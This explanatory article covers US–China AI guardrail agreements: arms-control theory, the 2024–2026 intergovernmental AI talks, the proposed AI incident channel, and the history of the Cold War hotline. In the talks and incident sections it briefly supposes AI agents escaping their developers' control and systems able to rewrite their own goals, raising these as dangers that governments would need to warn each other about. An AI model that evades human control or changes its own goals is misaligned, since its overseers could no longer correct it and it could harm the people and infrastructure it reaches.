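# Limited guardrail agreements between the United States and China in AI scenarios

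## What limited guardrail agreements are

The United States and China compete over artificial intelligence (AI), but since 2024 their governments have also talked, with long gaps, about containing a few of its dangers. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent flew to Shenzhen planning to discuss AI safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for AI emergencies. Hours before he left, the administration tightened limits on Chinese access to American AI chips, according to the Los Angeles Times in *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

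A guardrail agreement is a narrow understanding between rivals that limits one danger or opens one channel while leaving the competition in place. By that definition, the talks and the chip rule are compatible, and Bessent also saw no contradiction between them. After the Shenzhen summit, he told CNBC that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He said the contest for AI supremacy would not affect that agreement, and he insisted that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. The Straits Times reported the interview in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

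Strictly, a détente is a lasting reduction of tension between rivals who remain rivals. It is broader than a guardrail agreement and develops more slowly, and either can exist without the other. Two governments may keep a crisis line open precisely because they are on terrible terms, while governments whose relations have long been improving may never write down any rules about AI. Newspapers often call the present relationship between the United States and China a détente. The Los Angeles Times described it as carefully managed, and CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), described it as fragile. Both were referring to the general calm between the two presidents, including on trade.

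Confidence-building measures, such as notifications and regular meetings, don't limit military forces but lower the risk that one side will misread the other. Many guardrail agreements consist only of such measures. A promise that humans will make a certain military decision goes a little further because it rules out one way of using military forces, even if it doesn't reduce the number of weapons.

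The term "scenario state" comes from scenario planning. Planners often imagine several possible futures and describe each by the conditions of a few variables. A scenario state is one of those defined conditions. For example, "limited guardrail agreements" is one state that the variable "US–China relations" can take. The definition has to be precise enough for two readers to agree on whether an imagined world fits it.

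### Why enemies make agreements

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave the classic definition of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), by Stimson Center co-founder Michael Krepon, calls it the most widely used. Schelling and Halperin wrote that the military relation between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither wants, to make the arms competition cheaper and less risky, and to keep any war that does come smaller and less violent.

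Jervis notes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that even the most hardline cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow could negotiate about something. Schelling and Halperin made the stronger claim that the two had a common interest in military policy itself, where most people expected to find the least.

Suppose two governments both prefer peace, but their weapons give a large advantage to whichever side fires first. If one comes to believe that war is likely, it has a reason to strike at once, because it expects the other side to attack if it waits. Its preparations then alarm the rival, which prepares in turn. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can lead to war even though neither government wanted one, so both benefit from anything that makes false alarms rarer or a first strike less rewarding.

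In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted in 2005), Schelling listed the interests that the United States and the Soviet Union shared. Both would gain from a smaller advantage in striking first, and from fewer occasions for panic, misunderstanding or loss of control. Neither wanted a third party to drag it into a war. Both might save some money by forgoing measures that cancel out when both sides take them. This common interest, he wrote, "does not depend on trust and good faith". He thought that open distrust might even help, since pretending to trust each other makes it harder for the two sides to see what they share.

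AI fits some parts of this account better than others. The worry about false alarms applies directly wherever a military uses AI to detect an attack or advise on a response. Third parties matter more than they did in 1960, because governments owned the missiles that Schelling wrote about, while private companies build the leading AI systems and sell access to them. If a criminal group used AI to run a cyberattack and one government mistook it for the other's work, a direct line between the two would be useful. The aim of making the competition less risky also applies to AI. The Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) proposes a modest goal for official talks, which is for each side to see enough of what the other fears from AI, and what it is doing about those fears, that suspicion does not become an excuse for reckless acceleration. The aim of saving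 money fits poorly, because the two countries would have to build less AI to spend less on it, and guardrail agreements do not limit how much they build.

Schelling and Halperin did not see such measures as a first step toward disarmament. They set no ultimate goal, as Krepon points out in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), and they allowed that arms control might mean more of some weapons as well as fewer of others. Schelling also wrote of "arrangements superimposed on existing armaments", a description that fits most AI guardrails. So a scenario should not treat a hotline as a sign that a treaty is coming; the hotline has to be worth having on its own. Donald Brennan, who edited another of the founding books on arms control in 1961, held that a control measure should remove more hazard than it introduces. Guardrails can introduce hazards because a government can lie over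 a hotline, and a side that believes a pledge can let down its guard.

The theory's weak point, as Jervis explains, is that it treats the two sides as interchangeable and equally frightened. If one side is in fact aggressive, failing to deter it may lead to war, and reassurance may do harm. Jervis thinks some common ground survives even then, because an aggressive state can also stumble into a war it does not want, but good military policy and good arms control overlap less. The same disagreement appears in the AI debate. Trump has said that the United States must win the race and has called the alternative "not acceptable". Someone who holds that view will ask whether each proposed agreement slows America down, and will accept only proposals that demand very little of the United States.

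### Three kinds of agreement

Agreements between rivals differ in what they require of the parties. Some require them only to communicate, for example by answering a hotline, attending meetings or warning of accidents. Others require them to act in certain ways, such as keeping their ships at a distance or having a person make launch decisions. The most demanding require them to give up a capability, such as a class of missile or AI training runs above a certain size.

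Definitions of arms control from the early 1960s differ on whether communication counts. Robert Bowie, a contributor to Brennan's book, included only agreements that regulate some aspect of the parties' military capability or potential, which excludes a telephone line. Schelling and Halperin included any cooperation between potential enemies over their military establishments. Their definition suits the AI case better because much of what the United States and China have discussed is communication.

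The three kinds of agreement differ a good deal in how much a government loses if the other side cheats. A government that maintains its end of a hotline loses almost nothing if the other side does not answer. One that follows a rule of behaviour keeps its ships and AI models, and can drop the rule as soon as its rival does. A government that has scrapped a capability cannot restore it as quickly, so before signing it will want verification, which is a way to check that the other side is keeping the agreement.

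A pledge that humans will decide on nuclear use is better classed as a rule of behaviour than as the surrender of a capability, because both militaries can keep building AI for other purposes and neither has to dismantle anything. The case is borderline because the pledge could also be seen as giving up automated launch.

In the limited-guardrail state, the two governments have agreements on communication and behaviour, but few or none that take away a capability. American chip controls, which reduce what Chinese companies can build, are part of the competition rather than a guardrail because Washington imposes them without Beijing's consent.

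The most demanding kind of agreement is missing partly for political reasons. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026 that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". American officials say that export controls are not up for negotiation.

Schelling's essay offers two further reasons, neither of which depends on who is in office. First, a limit on a single capability is usually biased, because it restricts one side more than the other. These inequalities tend to cancel out when negotiators combine many limits in one package, but if they split the package into pieces small enough to analyse properly, each piece may be too lopsided for one side to sign. Second, limits become outdated. A satellite that both sides welcomed as a source of warning may a year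 later look like a device for choosing targets, which undermines the case for permitting it. AI systems change faster than satellites did, so a ceiling that made sense when diplomats drafted it could be irrelevant by the time it took effect.

The Korea Times column argues against a package deal. It opposes linkage, the practice of making progress on one issue depend on the other side's behaviour on another, and calls for keeping AI talks separate from the rest of the economic contest so that neither side can use grave dangers as bargaining chips. This position is compatible with the argument about bias as long as each guardrail agreement requires little of either side, although that argument might seem to count against such agreements because they are small pieces by definition. A country needs no compensation for answering a telephone, but one that gave up its largest training runs would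 want something substantial in return, and negotiators would soon be assembling the package that the column warns against.

### The alternatives to this state

A set of AI scenarios needs other states for US–China relations to take, and four are worth defining.

In an unmanaged race, both governments push AI forward as fast as they can, with no working limits or communication channel between them. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the reasoning to the Los Angeles Times: if the winner takes everything, the United States has to accelerate to win.

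Threats can also keep the peace without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the prospect of sabotage by rivals, for instance through cyberattacks, discourages states from pursuing destabilising AI projects. They model the idea on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, and say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

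Under a treaty that caps AI development, both countries would stay below an agreed level of capability or computing power and accept some way of checking each other's compliance. In an armed conflict between them, most agreements lapse, though perhaps not all. Jervis recalls that poison gas was not used on the battlefield throughout the Second World War.

Under limited guardrails, the governments of the United States and China keep some limit or channel in working order while they race, but nothing between the two countries holds back the AI projects themselves. An unmanaged race differs only in lacking a working limit or channel. In the other two peacetime states, something does hold the projects back. Fear of sabotage does so under mutual assured AI malfunction, and an agreed ceiling does so under a treaty.

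Real situations will mix these features. Two governments could run a hotline while threatening each other's data centres, which would be consistent with Schelling's views, since the measures he favoured were based on deterrence. A scenario writer can classify such a case by asking what is slowing the AI projects down. If it is the threats, the scenario belongs under peace by threats, even if the governments also have a hotline.

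### Four types of guardrail

Talks and hotlines are agreements to communicate. Talks are scheduled meetings at which officials compare fears and proposals. The United States currently calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the two countries agreed to in September 2026 (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name can mislead because "super intelligence" has been the Trump administration's official term for AI since 2026. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term to mean AI beyond human ability, but in US documents it does not have that meaning.

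A hotline is a standing, direct communication link between governments for use in a crisis. The AI version is the incident channel, a US–China link for warnings about serious AI incidents. Trump and Xi agreed to set it up, according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Human-control pledges and rules of conduct concern behaviour. A human-control pledge is a statement that humans, not AI, will make a given military decision. The United States and China first made one jointly in November 2024, on the decision to use nuclear weapons. It concerns nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. The understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen extends to major military operations of any sort.

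Rules of conduct are agreed behaviour for forces that meet at close range. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which set out how naval crews should act when they came near one another. The agreement relied on there being a crew on each side to follow the rules, which can no longer be assumed now that some ships and aircraft are uncrewed.

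## Government talks on AI risk, from Geneva 2024 to Shenzhen 2026

Of the four types of guardrail, talks require the least from a government, because its officials can attend a meeting without conceding anything. But the other types often depend on talks. Suppose Washington warns Beijing that an American AI agent has escaped its developer's control. The warning helps only if the official who receives it knows what kind of event the Americans mean, has some reason to believe them, and understands why they consider it urgent. Regular talks can give that official shared terms, familiar counterparts and a sense of what the other side fears.

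The two governments have had three years to build guardrails. In that time they announced AI talks three times, in November 2023, May 2026 and September 2026. Public reports confirm only two sessions, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026.

### Woodside and Geneva

On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met at the Filoli estate, south of San Francisco, and agreed to start government talks on AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency link for AI between the two capitals. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom relayed the Chinese announcement in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα θα πραγματοποιήσουν κυβερνητικές συνομιλίες για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2023), along with reactions from Chinese observers, who welcomed the talks and in the same statements urged Washington to stop suppressing China's technology companies. Chinese commentators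 were therefore already linking AI safety to the technology restrictions six months before the talks began.

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. In separate summaries, both governments called the discussion constructive. The Americans also called it candid and reported that they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote that both sides recognised risks as well as opportunities, and that its delegation had protested against American restrictions on China's AI sector. It also said the United Nations should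 be the main venue for governing AI.

Four people who attended described a worse meeting to the Los Angeles Times than either summary suggests. They said a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. When the Americans brought up runaway AI (systems that escape human control), the Chinese officials treated the subject as academic and soon turned to American export controls.

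The Chinese ministry's summary also records the protest over restrictions, but it does not mention Chinese officials dismissing runaway AI. That claim rests on the four participants, of whom the newspaper names only Daniel Remler, an American who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden.

American officials still disagree about what the Chinese reaction meant. Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, takes it as sincere. He thinks Chinese officials were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely a system that can do any intellectual task a human can) and cared more about spreading AI through the economy, so talk of losing control of frontier models seemed to them "a bit abstract". Remler doubts that they were that uninterested in AGI or that unaware of its risks. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American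 AI closely, and that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories have complained openly about their lack of computing power. He thinks China trails because it lacks chips, and that its professed indifference to the race is not a deliberate strategy.

The Chinese delegation's turn to the subject of export controls in Geneva fits both views. The delegation may have found loss of control far-fetched, or it may have cared about the risk but wanted to look unconcerned while it bargained. A single meeting could hardly show which was true. Several meetings might have, because officials who take a danger seriously tend to have staff working on it, and their questions become more specific over time.

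No second round followed. Geneva took place less than six months before the US presidential election, and its poor result gave neither side much reason to meet again soon. The presidents nonetheless reached an understanding on AI and nuclear weapons in Peru that November, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal". He told the Los Angeles Times that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that the new administration took a far more laissez-faire view of AI and showed little interest. Sullivan isn't a neutral witness, since his successors dropped his project. But no official AI dialogue took place in the first twenty months of Trump's second term, which supports his account.

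### How the talks came back

The talks resumed because a new AI model's ability to break into computer systems alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. The American company Anthropic introduced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, people in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that threatened government databases, banks and health systems. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair".

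After Mythos, the two sides had a danger they could both recognise without agreeing about AGI, which they had lacked in Geneva. A Chinese official who considers runaway AI a theoretical problem still has to worry about an American model that can find a way into Chinese banks, and about criminals getting hold of something similar.

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, American and Chinese officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel like those the two countries have in other sensitive areas, but that what form it would take and how formal it would be were still undecided. Mehta, the Washington analyst who described the case for an all-out race, said that American policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal discussions with China on governing AI.

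Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The following Tuesday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Global Times, *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*). The South China Morning Post (2026) described it as a formal dialogue on improving AI governance. The agreement contained little else. The specialists whom Stanford's DigiChina project consulted for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the summit's new channels were, while a commentary from Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful about long-term AI cooperation.

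The two governments also presented the summit differently. According to Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the White House emphasized a set of deals, while Beijing emphasized a doctrine about how the two powers should get along. Liu (2026) called the outcome "a mutually useful ambiguity".

Two months later, the governments had still released few details about the dialogue, as Vincent Chow noted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Then, on 21 July, Reuters reported that the first session would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that it would be the first under Trump.

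Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage, according to Asia Times (2026), especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July. They also expected Washington to keep tightening its controls on Chinese AI. This account leaves out Mythos, and it suits Beijing if the Americans appear to be the ones asking for talks. But it shows that people in each country can see the other side's willingness to talk as a move in the AI race, which is roughly how Sullivan says Chinese officials treat American proposals.

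### The September session in New York

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's economic negotiations with the United States, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* reports that they talked for about eight hours, joined by the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and his Chinese counterpart, Li Chenggang. Bessent told reporters that the Americans had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of incidents such as security threats. The two sides had also discussed a standing mechanism, the "US-China AI dialogue", and agreed to meet again.

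It is not publicly known how much of the eight hours went to AI. The agenda also included extending a truce in the trade war and maintaining the supply of rare earth magnets to American manufacturers. The Chinese state news agency's report, which China Daily carried as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence on AI, at the end, despite the headline.

China's Commerce Ministry later gave the session a more formal status. It announced that Bessent and He had set up the AI dialogue within the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, and that the dialogue's first session, on the risks and benefits of AI, had already taken place. Global Times carried the statement in *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

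Diplomats and security officials handled AI in Geneva, whereas Bessent and He now handle it within the trade talks. The new arrangement has strengths. Both men rank far above the officials who met in Geneva and report directly to their presidents, and trade gives them reasons to keep meeting even when there is nothing to say about AI. Its weakness is that they also bargain over tariffs, rare earths and investment, which is the mixing that the Korea Times columnist warned against. The two governments may still keep the issues separate, since negotiators can settle one item and leave another open. But either side can now postpone the AI session to show displeasure about trade without canceling anything else.

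### Two texts of one agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington was from 23 to 25 September. At the White House, he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Trump agreed that the dialogue on AI should continue. He also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to a November Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

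The governments published no joint document. The White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the Friday evening, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its lines on AI. The next day China released a list of eight outcomes, which Xinhua, the state news agency, published as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, used the same words for the AI item, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows by quoting both governments.

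| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Standing | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
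| Emergency link | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such item |

Apart from the name, the two versions are so similar that the negotiators probably worked from a common draft. Both commit the governments to another meeting and an incident channel, but neither defines an incident. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what kind of notice each side would give.

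The disagreement over the name is harder to explain. The fact sheet presents the new term as agreed by the two leaders, and *白宫发布“公平与对等”对华关系事实清单* (2026), a detailed summary in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, describes it as replacing "artificial intelligence". But the Chinese government kept using the old term. On 28 September, Guo told reporters that Beijing was ready to keep up exchanges through "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Xi may have accepted that Americans would use the new term without promising that Chinese officials would, or the White House may have overstated what he had accepted.

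The mismatch does no immediate harm and lets each side use the name that works best with its domestic audience, but it could cause trouble later. A Chinese official who takes the American title to mean AI beyond human ability might conclude that the dialogue covers only the remote dangers his colleagues dismissed in Geneva, not bank fraud committed with an ordinary chatbot.

The governments disagreed about which talks were the first. Yeni Şafak reported that the US administration considered the November talks the first, while the Chinese Commerce Ministry counted New York as the first. The fact sheet's phrase "the next exchange" supports the Chinese count.

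The AI item may matter less than its subject suggests. Xinhua lists it seventh of eight items, after cooperation against drug trafficking and before the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the analysts it cited valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen and the missing round

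Bessent raised expectations again on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private group in New York. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In September he had suggested a harder agenda, with procedures for handling AI agents that nobody can control and for keeping cyber and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. The Chinese side reportedly dismissed the subject of uncontrollable agents as academic in 2024.

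On 17 November, two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Afterwards Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi had discussed super intelligence, shared a strong interest in it, and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's account of the interview, also reports that Trump said the same day that he opposes strong regulation of super intelligence and won't allow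 it. Together, these remarks suggest that he had very limited guardrails in mind.

The Chinese business magazine Caixin headlined its report of the meeting with Xi's view that China and the United States should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The headline also appears beside a later Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). In his public opening remarks, Xi talked about the overall relationship and the need to manage differences, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

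These accounts are consistent with each other and with Bessent's description of an understanding about major military operations. But Trump said there were guardrails without describing them, and the Caixin headline gives a principle without specifying who must do what, so neither gives officials anything to carry out.

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. UDN, the website of a Taiwanese newspaper group, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a session for November 27 and that their teams were settling the agenda and participants. On November 24, the Caixin commentary still gave only the month for the next dialogue. In early December, The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, relayed a South China Morning Post report that the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear. According to that report, Bessent and He did not appear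 to have held a follow-up meeting on AI during the Shenzhen summit.

By early December no public report had confirmed a session on 27 November. The officials may have postponed it, or they may have met quietly or online, as they did on 13 November for the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, which the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced within a week. In September The Korea Times took the fact sheet to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and the governments may also regard that conversation as the promised exchange. If so, both kept their promise, but the exchange between experts that Bessent described on 10 November would still not have taken place.

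Trump and Xi expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the Group of 20 summit in Miami later in December. The meeting is an early chance for them to announce a date or let the matter drop.

### What the talks have delivered

The talks have produced very little shared vocabulary. The two governments use different names for the dialogue, and experts in China are still asking for basic definitions. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said the two sides should agree on what "AI accident" means and which incidents a country must report. The Free Press Journal carried his remarks more than two months after the presidents agreed to set up a channel for such incidents.

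The record on counterparts is better. Bessent and He know each other well from the trade negotiations, and each would know whom to call in an AI emergency. That is an improvement on 2025, when no dialogue existed and the contacts from Geneva had lapsed. But it depends heavily on individuals. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and the Geneva contacts did not survive one change of administration. Ties between career officials would survive better, but the governments have not named any who will do the regular work.

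Each side has learned more about the other's fears since 2024, though only partly through the talks. Geneva showed the Americans how strongly Beijing objects to export controls, but the Chinese press had already reported this widely. By late 2026 some prominent Chinese experts were discussing dangers that had seemed academic in Geneva, including loss of control. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told the Hong Kong forum that he favoured limits on systems that could rewrite their own goals, but that regulators should not slow AI as a whole. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Both were speaking as scholars and advisers at a public event, so their remarks don't establish what He Lifeng's team says in private.

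The argument for continuing the talks is mostly about information. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going". Chow quotes her calling dialogue a matter of self-preservation and asking whether the United States wants to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Like Schelling's argument, hers doesn't require any goodwill from Beijing. But Chinese officials can read her remarks too, and a delegation that expects the other side to look for weaknesses will prepare its answers accordingly.

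The two countries may also gain unequally from meeting. If Remler is right that Chinese technologists already watch American AI closely, China has less to learn from a meeting than the United States does, so it can more easily wait or ask for something in return.

Critics can point first to the slow pace of the talks. Six months passed between Woodside and Geneva, and another 28 between Geneva and New York. Xi seemed serious about an emergency link in November 2023, but the two governments took almost three years to agree to create one, and there has been no public sign since then that it works. Over the same period, AI models went from writing passable computer code to being capable enough to frighten the people who defend banks. Talks that advance only when a president visits will usually come after the event that made them necessary, as they did with Mythos.

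Delay would do more damage if either government postponed its own safety measures while waiting for the other, but there is little evidence that the dialogue has caused this. Trump opposes strong regulation for reasons unrelated to the talks. The law scholar Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin commentary, considers the September agreement a good first step, but notes that an incident-reporting system only begins to work after something has gone wrong. He wants the next round to address what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and he believes that an idea that has become US policy is an obstacle to this.

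Remler and other sceptics also fear that bargaining over chips will repeat the pattern of earlier negotiations, such as those over China's entry to the World Trade Organization and over hacking under President Barack Obama. In those talks, according to the Los Angeles Times, Beijing pleaded that it was behind and won easier terms, and Washington later regretted the deal. This has not happened publicly with AI. The Trump administration tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the presidents reached no breakthrough on them there.

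The evidence so far points to a different danger, that disputes over chips will crowd out the talks, as they did in Geneva. The November session was due within two weeks of the new restrictions, and nobody has confirmed that it happened. No public evidence connects the two, and the trade negotiators had many other issues to handle that month. A published date and list of attending officials for the next session would be the simplest sign that the dialogue can survive a dispute over chips.

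## Hotlines and the AI incident channel

The incident channel is likely to matter more in an emergency than the other AI items Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. News reports often call it a hotline, after the link that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. That link sped up messages between the two capitals, which had taken hours to arrive. In an AI incident, the longest delay is likely to come before either government has anything to report.

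### The steps of a crisis message

For a warning to prevent a clash, seven things have to happen in order. Someone notices that something has gone wrong (detection) and works out who or what caused it (attribution). A government decides to tell its rival and sends the message. The message reaches a person with the authority to act on it, who believes it and responds without making matters worse.

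An intruder in a computer network may go unnoticed for weeks, and the company whose AI system caused the damage may learn of it after the victim does.

Attribution is often harder with AI than with missiles. An AI agent can work through servers in several countries, and the victim sees the same traffic whether the agent's operator ordered the attack or lost control of the agent. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

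A government that knows its own side caused an AI incident may still keep quiet, because warning the other country would mean admitting a failure and may reveal what its AI can do. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public statement until two days later, after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout.

Transmission was slow in 1962 and is almost instant now, but a response can still be delayed if the duty officer who receives the message has no power to act on it.

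A government's claim that an AI incident was an accident is hard to believe, because a government that had ordered an attack would make the same claim. The recipient needs something to check the claim against.

Finally, a government's response to an accident can turn it into a conflict. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes how a government might retaliate after an AI-powered military system causes a crisis. If it retaliates with AI-enabled weapons of its own, those weapons can fail too.

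Better equipment speeds up transmission but does little for the other six steps. A written agreement can help with receipt by obliging each side to pass messages on, and with the decision to tell by defining what each side must report.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev negotiated through embassies and telegraph offices. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October, which offered a way out, took roughly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. While Kennedy's advisers were still discussing their reply, a second, harsher message arrived by radio. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later recalled giving his coded cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. He did so over Radio Moscow because a broadcast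 was quicker than a cable.

Both governments had already proposed better links. PNND, a network of legislators who work on nuclear disarmament, traces the idea to 1954. But the Soviet Union had made its proposal part of a plan for general disarmament and would not consider it separately, according to the historical narrative that accompanies the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). After the crisis, an American working paper of 12 December 1962 listed several measures that the two sides could adopt separately or together. Their negotiators signed the communications measure in Geneva on 20 June 1963.

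The memorandum is only a few sentences long. Each government promised to keep its end of the link running continuously and to deliver any message promptly to its head of government, but neither promised to answer. A technical annex routed the cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as the backup. It also specified who would supply the teleprinters, how the embassies would deliver the coding tapes and how the two countries would split the costs. The link went into service on 30 August, ten weeks after the signing.

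The hotline carried typed text, not the telephone calls shown in films. The usual explanation is that a leader on the telephone may answer before thinking, and an interpreter may get a phrase wrong without anyone noticing. Under the annex, Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each government received the other's exact words and used its own translators.

The negotiators did not define what counted as an emergency. The Americans argued in their working paper that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list every situation in advance. Their one example was a military crisis that threatened either country's security and moved too fast for normal diplomacy. This vagueness did little harm because the link served two heads of government, who could judge for themselves when to use it.

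During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the United States used the hotline to prevent a misunderstanding about the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that US carrier aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the information to Egypt's president. Johnson's message was fairly easy to believe because it gave an innocent explanation for flights that Soviet ships nearby could watch.

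In 1971 the two countries agreed to add two satellite circuits to the link and more terminals in each country, as Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* records. Under the *Annex to the Agreement*, they kept the old circuits running until both sides were satisfied with the new ones. They modernised the link again in 1984, when they added facsimile transmission, and in 1988.

In September 1987 Washington and Moscow also agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital. Staff at these centres routinely notify each other of events such as missile launches, so they are in practice when something unusual happens. According to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a State Department official directs the American centre, with a senior serving military officer as deputy. The AI incident channel, which is for warnings about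 particular events, has more in common with these centres than with the leaders' hotline.

Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader measures would follow. Some did, beginning with a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but the hotline would have been worth having even without them.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had crisis links since the late 1990s, but unanswered calls have been a bigger problem than faulty equipment. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island in April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days after they landed on Hainan.

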